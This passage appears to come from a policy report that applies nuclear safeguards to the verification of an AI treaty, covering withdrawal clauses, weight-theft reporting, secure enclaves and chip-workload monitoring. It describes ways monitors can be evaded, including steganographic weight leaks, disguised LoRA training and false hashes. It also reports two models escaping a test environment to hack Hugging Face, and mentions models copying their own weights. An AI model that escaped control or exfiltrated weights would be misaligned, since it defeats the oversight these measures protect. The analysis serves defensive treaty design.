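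The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports that South Korea gave formal notice that it intends to consult on a safeguards arrangement, as part of its plan to launch a submarine in the mid-2030s. South Korea already had American consent to use fuel enriched to below 20 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

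### A dangerous gap or a workable bargain

China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda. In a joint statement in February 2022, China and Russia said that the submarine plan posed serious risks of nuclear proliferation. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) answers China's more recent objections. It rejects claims that the plan breaches the partners' obligations and that they intend to bypass the Board. It also argues that the treaty permits transfers of nuclear material at any level of enrichment if the material is not for weapons and the transfer respects safeguards.

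The critics' best argument is about the fuel, because the American and British navies use only uranium enriched above 90 per cent, which is directly usable in a weapon. Philippe points out that a state could, with the IAEA's agreement, stockpile such uranium outside safeguards and process it in uninspected plants without breaching its safeguards agreement. Inspectors would then have little more than the state's promise that none of it was going into a bomb. Even if Australia keeps its promise, other states could ask for the same terms. InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every later applicant, and South Korea has since applied.

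Critics also object to how little outsiders know. Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, finds little evidence that, after more than four years of talks, the Board or member states have clear technical details of Australia's reactors and fuel. The AUKUS partners reply that every state may negotiate with the IAEA in confidence. Both points are fair, but Rauf's complaint is partly about paragraph 14 itself, which protects classified details.

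Defenders of paragraph 14 can argue that removing it would leave inspectors worse off. INFCIRC/153 applies safeguards only to peaceful activities, so without the paragraph there would be no agreed procedure for material that a state moved into a legal military activity. The paragraph at least requires notice, a running total and a return to safeguards. Australia would also receive its fuel inside sealed equipment, from suppliers with their own reasons to prevent diversion. In the EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), the European Union welcomed the fact that Australia had provided the required information.

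The text of paragraph 14 supports the critics, since it gives inspectors no right to see withdrawn fuel. The defenders rely largely on what Australia has offered beyond the text, including extra verification and access. In April 2026, Grossi said that inspectors in South Korea must be able to check that the material serves only as a submarine's engine, according to The Korea Times. That is more than the paragraph requires. If the first arrangements include such checks, later applicants will find them hard to refuse, but the text will not require anyone to accept them.

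### Checking a sealed reactor core

The simplest proposal is Philippe's international norm of keeping naval fuel enrichment below 20 per cent, which France's eleven nuclear vessels already met in 2014. A state that diverted such fuel would have to enrich it further before making a weapon, and inspectors might detect this. FAS's *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2017) adds verified limits on the amount of enriched uranium in naval use.

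Philippe would also keep naval fuel in a separate, safeguarded stockpile. Inspectors would verify how much uranium-235 and uranium-238 each core contained without seeing its design, and all fuel that entered the stockpile would eventually return to civilian safeguards. The amount of uranium-235 sets an upper limit on how long a core can run before refuelling but does not reveal the submarine's tactical performance.

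Inspectors still have to confirm that the core remains in the submarine. They could place small pieces of metal near the reactor, where neutrons would make them radioactive in proportion to the energy it produces, but someone would have to board the vessel to measure them. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (Cogswell and Huber, 2021) proposes measuring antineutrinos instead. These particles pass easily through a hull, and a reactor keeps emitting them for months after it shuts down. A detector beneath a submarine in port could pick them up.

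By one calculation, a 100-kilogram detector would be enough to check whether a single submarine still had its reactor core after its first patrol. In two months, it would record about 11 antineutrinos from the reactor and two or three false signals. It would catch a missing core 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

The strength of the signal could also reveal how hard the reactor had worked, and so roughly how far the submarine had travelled. It depends on the energy, E, that the reactor produced and its distance, d, from the detector:

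signal ∝ E / d²

The navy could therefore move the detector anywhere between 5 and 7.1 metres from the core without telling inspectors the distance. Since (7.1/5)² is about 2, a patrol that used twice the energy could produce the same reading. Inspectors would learn that a reactor was present and had produced at least a certain amount of energy, but not the details of the patrol.

A second submarine berthed alongside could distort the reading, and correcting for it would require detectors weighing one or two tonnes. These results come from calculations, and one assumption about false signals had not been tested. The method also cannot account for fuel that a state made for its navy but never loaded, so inspectors would still need Philippe's stockpile records.

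### A military withdrawal clause for AI models

An AI treaty could contain a similar clause. A state would declare that it had moved a copy of a covered model to military use, without saying which use. The notice could identify the model by its hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. Any change to the file would change the hash. The treaty body could test the model before the copy left ordinary monitoring, much as the IAEA wants to verify fuel before it enters an arrangement.

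Even a notice without details would reveal something new. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and has no comparable withdrawal procedure. If a treaty with this clause had covered Claude Gov, the Pentagon would have had to declare it months before Anthropic announced it, but would not have had to describe any operation.

The state's undertaking is harder to write for AI models. Paragraph 14 rules out explosive devices, but a treaty based on training computation does not ban a particular weapon that the undertaking could name. The state could instead promise not to train the withdrawn copy beyond a fixed amount of computation, such as the 10²³ FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans post-training. This promise would apply whatever the model was for, but it would permit almost all the military fine-tuning described earlier.

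The precedent fits worst on quantity. Philippe estimates that the core of a Brazilian submarine would contain about 2,700 kilograms of uranium. Withdrawing it would shrink Brazil's civilian stock by that amount, and the used fuel must eventually come back under safeguards. A ministry that withdraws a copy of a model leaves the original in civilian service and has nothing it must return. A state could therefore declare every model it had on the first day without giving anything up, which would make the notices useless, or declare none without creating a shortfall in any inventory.

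Chips could partly stand in for the missing quantity, because a state cannot copy them. The state would withdraw a stated number of chips with the model and return them to monitoring after an agreed period. The number of chips and the length of the period would limit how much further training the state could do on them. At 40 per cent of peak, sixteen H100s would need about six months to reach 10²³ FLOP. If the state withdrew them for three months, it could not use them to break the promise at that speed, and nobody would have to inspect how it used them. But a ministry serving thousands of users might want 1,000 chips, which would reach the limit in about three days.

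For larger clusters, the treaty body would need a counterpart to the antineutrino detector, a device that showed only whether a large training run had taken place. It might measure the traffic between chips, but a state could probably disguise that more easily than a reactor's antineutrinos. Even after the chips were returned, the army could keep the model's weights on a disk and run them on other hardware.

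An expiry date would not recover the copy either, but requiring states to renew each withdrawal every year would keep the list of military models current. The rule on re-entry is easier to apply to AI models. A withdrawn model, and anything derived from it, could come back under the treaty when the state passed it to a civilian agency, a company or an ally. The recipient could also be required to report the transfer.

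Suppliers could provide another check. After press reports in 2024 that France would continue to assist Brazil's submarine programme, the IAEA asked France for relevant information. France replied about five months later that the cooperation, which began in 2008, concerned the submarines' conventional components. A treaty body could similarly compare a state's notices with the deliveries a developer reports, but this would not work for open-weight models that a ministry had downloaded.

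An AI treaty would also need a standard arrangement that states could use at once. Australia has been talking to the IAEA for five years about submarines that will serve for decades, while an armed force may replace its AI models several times a year. The treaty would also have to bind the United States and China, which do not need paragraph 14 for their own submarines because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as nuclear-weapon states and does not require safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

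## Accounting for missing nuclear material and reporting stolen model weights

A withdrawal clause covers only the copies that a state admits to taking. To detect nuclear material that leaves a plant without notice, inspectors compare the operator's records with measurements of what the plant holds. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. AI developers have no equivalent figure, so other states learn that a model has been stolen only if somebody notices the theft and reports it.

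### How inspectors balance the books

A plant's operator measures the stock at the start and end of a period, usually a year, and records everything that arrives or leaves in between:

MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg at the end of the year, so if it has 560 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. A positive MUF means the plant holds less than its records show, and a negative one means it holds more. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the MUF for each accounting area, along with the limits of accuracy.

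The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure is larger than the 4 kg or so that a well-designed weapon needs because it allows for losses during manufacture, according to BioEd Online's *Plutonium books don't balance*. The imaginary plant is therefore missing five significant quantities on paper. This doesn't prove theft, because inputs and outputs inevitably fail to match exactly where a plant handles large amounts of plutonium, according to *Data* from CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that monitors nuclear power.

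How large the mismatch becomes depends on the kind of measurement error. Suppose the 8,000 kg arrives in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement has an independent random error of 1 per cent, or 0.2 kg. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel:

random error: 0.2 kg × √400 = 4 kg

A badly calibrated instrument makes the same mistake every time. If it reads all the inputs 1 per cent too high, nothing cancels:

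calibration error: 8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

If the standard deviation of the balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without theft, they should raise an alarm when about 132 kg appears to be missing. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing from the balance alone. In an early report, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, warned that diversions of significant quantities might go undetected at large plants for this reason. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras, and it takes its own measurements because an operator could falsify the books.

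### Tokai and THORP

In January 2003 Japan admitted that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium, nearly 26 significant quantities, at its Tokai reprocessing plant. OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium* reports that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg since 1977, about 3 per cent less than estimated. Experts found the gap surprisingly large because measurements of liquid plutonium are normally accurate to 1 per cent or better.

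But the estimate may have been wrong. GAO found that the US Department of Energy could only calculate the plutonium in spent fuel, using a formula with an average uncertainty of about 10 per cent. A much smaller error would explain the whole gap at Tokai. The shortfall had built up over a quarter of a century, and no one could tell from the total whether any of it had been taken.

At Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), the accounts did reveal a real loss. According to the US Department of Energy, a pipe began leaking dissolved fuel in about July 2004 and broke completely around 15 January 2005. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* says staff discovered the leak in April, when calculations showed a discrepancy between inputs and outputs. By then, 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of a shielded cell. It contained 22 tonnes of uranium and about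 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

Staff detected the leak eight or nine months after it began and about three months after the complete break. They could have found it sooner, because the liquid level and temperature in the cell rose quickly in January. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, blame a culture that tolerated alarms. The plutonium never left the building, and it was mixed with highly radioactive waste that would have made it very hard to steal.

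People who study nuclear accounts disagree about how much error is acceptable. The books at Sellafield, which includes THORP, showed about 30 kg of plutonium missing, an amount within the expected margin. Keith Barnham, a physicist who has studied British nuclear accounting, still told BioEd Online that such uncertainty was "just not good enough". BNFL, the site's operator, said that its balances showed gains in some years and losses in others, according to the environmental news site edie. This is a fair defence if the errors are random, but it would not explain losses that continued year after year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* takes the strictest position, that states should forbid commercial reprocessing unless they have highly credible assurances against diversion.

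### Why a copied model leaves no gap

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer's balance would be zero whether or not anyone had stolen them. The developer can instead list the authorised copies, of which there may be many because each group of servers running a model needs its own. It can also log each time a person or program reads the weights file. These records help only if they are complete and unaltered.

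Outgoing data is the closest thing to a material balance. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, about the size of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. A link that carries one gigabit per second would transfer it in:

(8 × 10¹² bits) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

An operator could subtract the answers it knows it sent to customers from all the data that left the building. The chatbot in the earlier example, with 100 million users who each receive 1,000 tokens a day, would send about 400 gigabytes of text daily at four bytes per token. If the operator could account for this to within 1 per cent, 4 gigabytes a day might go unexplained. At that rate, someone could remove a one-terabyte model unnoticed in 250 days. As at a reprocessing plant, the same percentage error leaves more unexplained as the total grows.

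This method works less well for the derivatives most relevant to a treaty on military AI. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, but a LoRA adapter might take up less than one. A thief who already had the original model, perhaps because its weights were public, would need only the adapter. Counting outgoing data also cannot detect weights carried out of the building on a storage drive, and a developer cannot count data leaving a customer's network, such as the one that holds the Pentagon's copies of Claude Gov.

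### Leaks and intrusions so far

The best-known loss of weights involved the first Llama models, which Meta offered in February 2023 only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back. ChatBIT's developers may have obtained LLaMA-13B from the leak or through an approved researcher.

The leak became known quickly because the person responsible made the files public. A foreign intelligence service would have kept them secret. The leaked models would also have fallen outside most later AI rules. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, below even the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

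Two incidents in October 2026 apparently involved no loss of weights. In the first, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents reportedly got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic said that they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

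In the other incident, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that the engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

In both cases, the evidence that no weights were lost comes from the company that held them. The companies are best placed to know, and no public evidence contradicts them. Still, a treaty body would have had to accept their word or ask for their logs.

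### When a developer must report a theft

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the clearest rule. Under the code, developers should report any serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere. They should report a breach even if they only have reasonable suspicion of it and nobody has been hurt. The first report must describe what happened, which model was involved and what the developer has done about it. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code binds only the companies that sign it, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

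California's rule is much narrower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign army stole a model and used it to sort intelligence reports, the developer would probably not have to report the theft alone. The developer's published safety framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, including from its own staff, but this duty does not cover reporting losses.

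New York briefly had a broader rule. According to the National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 could require developers to report theft, accidental release or escape of weights even without an injury, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026, which take effect in January 2027, replaced this rule with California's definition, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois uses the same injury condition, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the state's reporting deadline and who receives the reports.

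| Rule | When a theft of weights must be reported | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, known or reasonably suspected | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | It causes death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
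| New York, as signed in 2025 | It shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | State homeland security and emergency agency |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | It causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | It causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours | State emergency agency and attorney general |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

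An incident in July 2026 showed how little California's definition covers. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and the public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to incidents in which a model still in training or testing could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That change would not cover a person who copies OpenAI's own weights. In November, experts advising the state recommended broader incident reporting and independent checks throughout a model's development (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor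 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). A simple first step would be to remove the injury condition for stolen weights.

None of these rules was written to inform other countries. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. The duties also fall on developers, so a defence ministry that lost its copy of a model would not have to report it. A treaty could combine the European trigger with New York's 72-hour deadline, require that reports also go to the treaty body, and apply the duty to anyone who holds a covered model's weights. The duty would apply regardless of the model's purpose or whether the theft had hurt anyone.

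### Theft as cover for a transfer

Suppose a developer reports the theft of a declared model, and a year later inspectors find the same weights on a military network in the developer's country. The military may have obtained the stolen copy from the thief, or the developer may have given the military the model and invented the theft to hide the transfer.

A state that diverts plutonium may need a cover story for the shortfall in its books, whereas a state that copies model weights needs one only if somebody finds the copy. A theft report is therefore more believable if it is filed before the copy is found. But a state could file a false report early in case its copy is found, and an honest developer might not notice a real theft for months, just as THORP's staff overlooked their leak.

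Inspectors could ask who had read the file and where the data went. They could also check whether the developer had cut off access and called the police. Records outside the state's control, such as those of a foreign cloud company, would be the most useful, because a government could alter a domestic developer's logs or stage an investigation.

Even good evidence may not settle the question. Suppose one reported theft in ten is staged, and that the weights turn up on the country's own military network ten times as often after a staged theft as after a real one. Once inspectors have found them there, the probability that the theft was staged is:

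(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.53

This would justify a closer inspection, but it is too uncertain to support an accusation.

Nuclear safeguards mostly avoid this problem. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA looks for diversion to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so it does not have to establish what the material was used for or who took it. Protecting material from thieves is a separate task, known as physical protection. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) traces the history of both safeguards and physical protection.

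An AI treaty could similarly require every state to declare any copy of a covered model on its government networks, however the copy got there. A ministry that received stolen weights would have a few days to report or delete them. If inspectors later found an undeclared copy, the state would be in breach whether the developer had cooperated or been robbed. The ministry would gain nothing by staging a theft, and inspectors would not need to ask how the ministry had used the model.

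A heavy penalty for losing a model would give honest developers a reason to hide thefts, so it would be better to punish late reporting than the loss itself. New York already does something similar, with fines of $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for later ones, according to DWT. These sums are small for a frontier developer, and even smaller for a government that wants its army to have the model.

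A harder case is a government letting an ally "steal" a model to avoid asking for the supplier's consent. If both states had joined the treaty, the recipient would still have to declare its copy, but if the recipient had not joined, the treaty body would have only the first state's report of a theft and no right to search for the weights in the recipient's territory.

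## Proposals to keep model weights in monitored enclaves

A duty to declare every copy of a covered model would be easier to enforce if copies were harder to make. An enclave is a secured computing facility where the operator logs all access and weights cannot leave unnoticed. If states kept their covered models in enclaves, inspectors could watch a limited number of buildings instead of searching for files. However, engineers have mostly designed enclaves to prevent theft by outsiders, and a treaty body would also have to monitor the owner.

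### How custody would work

Custody would begin with a register. For each copy, the holder would submit the hash of the weights file, the hash of its parent model, the serial numbers of the machines allowed to hold it, and their location. Fine-tuning gives a model a new hash that can't be linked to the old one, so the parent's hash is needed to record which model it was derived from. Holders would not have to state a model's purpose.

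The operator would store the weights encrypted and divide the key among several parties. One standard method treats the key as a number, k, picks a second number, a, at random, and gives each party a point on the line:

f(x) = k + ax

If k is 7 and a is 3, three parties receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off k where x is zero. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line can pass through it from any value of k. (Real systems use far larger numbers and a slightly different arithmetic.)

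Suppose the developer, its government and the treaty body hold one point each, and unlocking the model takes any two. The developer and the government could then unlock it together without telling the treaty body. Requiring all three points would prevent this, but it would also give the treaty body a veto over an army's use of its own model. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic over a much weaker supposed veto, so a more realistic rule would give the treaty body notice of each unlocking but no power to stop it.

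A cap on outgoing data exploits the size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on by word of mouth. Suppose a military enclave serves 1,000 analysts who each receive 10,000 tokens a day. At four bytes per token, they need 40 megabytes. If the outgoing link carries no more than that, a thief who used the entire allowance would need:

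one-terabyte model: 10¹² / (4 × 10⁷) = 25,000 days, or 68 years

one-gigabyte adapter: 10⁹ / (4 × 10⁷) = 25 days

The cap protects a large model very well and a small military adapter hardly at all.

The last component is a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n − 1))

The treaty body needs to keep only the newest hash from the access log. If someone alters an old entry, every later hash changes and the newest one no longer matches. Inspectors could leave the entries unread until a dispute arose. The method cannot detect access that the software never recorded, so the logging device has to sit where the operator cannot bypass it.

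### Checking the answers that leave

An enclave has to send out answers, and a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in them. A language model chooses each token partly at random. If the server records its random numbers, a second computer with the same weights can recalculate an answer and flag tokens that the model should not have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such a scheme, which would lengthen a theft from two days to more than a year. The second computer could also hold back a suspicious answer until the server generated another.

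Such checks limit leaks but do not prevent them, as *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) acknowledges. In tests on four models, some hidden messages carrying a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected throughout the 250-response tests. At 0.03 bits per token, the chatbot in the earlier example, which produces 10¹¹ tokens a day, could leak at most 3 × 10⁹ bits a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take over seven years, but a one-gigabyte adapter would take less than three days. These are worst cases, since the thief would have to collect every answer and longer monitoring might catch the message. They suggest that a treaty body should prefer small enclaves with few users to large public services.

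### Security levels and the laboratories' position

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
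| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

A rival's most advanced military model would be a top-priority target, so an enclave for it would need level 5 security. The leading laboratories are well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. These sources are anonymous, but their account fits an earlier report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese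 Espionage, Report Says* (2025), which found that neither the laboratories nor existing data centres could protect weights from state-level attackers.

Work on standards has sped up since. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that wanted American laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years. By July 2026, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, had scheduled workshop talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and requirements for level 5. It also issued draft guidance on AI data centres, which the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) summarises. Some requirements for level 5 concern construction and hardware orders, which companies have to plan years ahead.

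Facilities that only run finished models could come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes building them to level 5. Designers would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect them with data diodes (links that can physically carry data in only one direction), and prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. The report concludes that states could build such centres today with proven technology. In slides from March 2026, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young list similar features, including fixed software, restricted deliveries and very few staff on site. They judge that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

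These restrictions would burden a commercial laboratory that changes its software constantly and serves customers over the internet. They suit an armed force better, and RAND recommends the design for national security. The design would also help a treaty body. If the software inside the enclave were fixed, a ministry would have to tune its model elsewhere and bring in a new file, and the treaty could require the ministry to register the file when it does so.

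Level 5 would not address copying by the enclave's owner, though, because the levels measure resistance to outside attackers and disloyal employees. If the government that runs an enclave wants an unregistered copy, the guards, administrators and key holders may all work for it. An enclave also protects only the file containing the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some know-how can pass to a rival in a brief conversation, and the rival could then train a similar model.

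### Verifying how chips are used

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices that either intercept data passing between chips or measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to evade all six.

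The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Their study also covers only thousands of chips running for months, which excludes nearly all the military tuning described earlier.

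Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain how inspectors could account for chip time. A data centre would record what its chips did, inspectors would check the records, partly by rerunning samples of the work, and the operator would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run. This resembles a nuclear material balance, with a similar weakness. Suppose a centre with 1,000 H100 chips can account for 99 per cent of a year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the remaining 87,600 chip-hours amount to:

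87,600 × 3,600 seconds × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is enough for nearly 300 of the one-billion-token tuning runs in the earlier example. An accounting system that could rule out the training of a new frontier model would miss all of them.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but have only a slow link to the outside, which can carry text but not the much larger flow of data that distributed training requires. This would obstruct large training runs spread over many groups. A single group of H100s running at 40 per cent of peak could still finish the one-billion-token tuning run in under two and a half hours.

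The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that its experts disagreed about whether, and how soon, chips could be made with built-in verification that rival states could rely on. The optimists thought the chips could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought they could not be built.

| Method | State of readiness | Stated lead time |
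|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Available, if the state allows access | None (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Available, with uncertain results | Relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Not given |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Needs design and testing, including a tamper-proof enclosure | Under two years for one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
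| Verification built into chips | Basic security features exist; protection against states does not | A few years (UN Scientific Advisory Board) |
| Rerunning work in a jointly trusted data centre | Needs a facility that every party considers secure | Years, with an early start (Scher and Thiergart) |

The lead times include engineering but not negotiation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends introducing controls in stages, starting with export controls and hardware tracking and adding multilateral inspection later, because waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a gap in controls while AI advances fastest.

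### Telling training from inference

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts by establishing whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. This distinction would be useful at a military enclave, which a state could declare for inference only. Inspectors could then look for training without learning what anyone had asked the model.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) identified the workload on one Nvidia H200 chip by clamping a probe around its power supply. Training, unlike inference, repeatedly updates the weights. Each update leaves a particularly clear trace because the chip is then mostly moving data in and out of memory, which draws less power.

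Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not encountered before. They then tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier caught three at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It did worse on the fourth, which used LoRA. The researchers could only estimate its overall detection rate at between 48 and 88 per cent, until they added a special rule that raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The difficulty with LoRA matters for a treaty on military AI because LoRA is a common way to adapt a model with little compute.

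Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different kind of detector on the same type of chip. It learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble it, so it needed no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

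The detector raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work on a single chip. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 1,000 chips would receive about 114 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips, and neither study tested this. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp used none above 21 billion.

The detector also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. With one badly assembled recording, it missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors could discover that fault by running known training as a test, but the test would not expose every kind of corrupted recording. They would therefore need to supervise the original recording closely, inside the enclave.

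### Military copies on classified networks

Monitored enclaves would matter most on classified networks, where states would also resist them most. Claude Gov already runs on networks that its developer cannot access, and a foreign inspector would have a weaker claim to enter than the developer does.

One option is managed access, in which the host admits inspectors but conceals what they do not need to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during an inspection. At a military enclave, inspectors could count the chips, check seals, attach current probes and compare the hash on a screen with the register. But a computer the state controls can display any hash the inspectors expect, and they cannot tell which model a logged-off machine runs. Inspectors could therefore establish how much hardware a ministry had, and perhaps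 whether it was being used for training, but not which weights were there. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal strategic information.

Jointly trusted hardware would solve the problem of the false hash. Rival states could build and guard a neutral data centre together, or inspect every part of a smaller device that calculated the hash itself. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order". A ministry would have to expose its weights, and perhaps classified questions, to a machine that its adversary had helped to build, and a single hidden flaw could leak them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a shared processor by recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors could later use the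 fingerprints to confirm that the data the state showed them had entered or left the cluster. The paper does not settle how to check that the declared work complied with the rules, and a defence ministry would still have to agree to show somebody the data.

Mathematical proofs would reveal the least. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation took place as described without disclosing the data in it. In principle, a ministry could prove that the model answering its analysts had the registered hash and that its weights had not changed, while keeping every question secret. This suits purpose-blind jurisdiction better than inspection, because the inspectors would have no content from which to infer a purpose. However, producing such a proof normally takes far more computation than the original work.

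Confidential computing is a cheaper substitute that recent chips already offer. The chip runs code that both sides have reviewed and releases only the result. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, this makes some verification possible now but is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could make. A state inspecting its own military would be best placed to attack the chip because it would possess the chip.

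Even a perfect proof would cover only the computers a state had declared. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as compute thresholds fall, monitoring known sites stays workable but finding hidden ones becomes unworkable. They cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the remaining chips have no known owner, and a modest military model needs perhaps sixteen chips.

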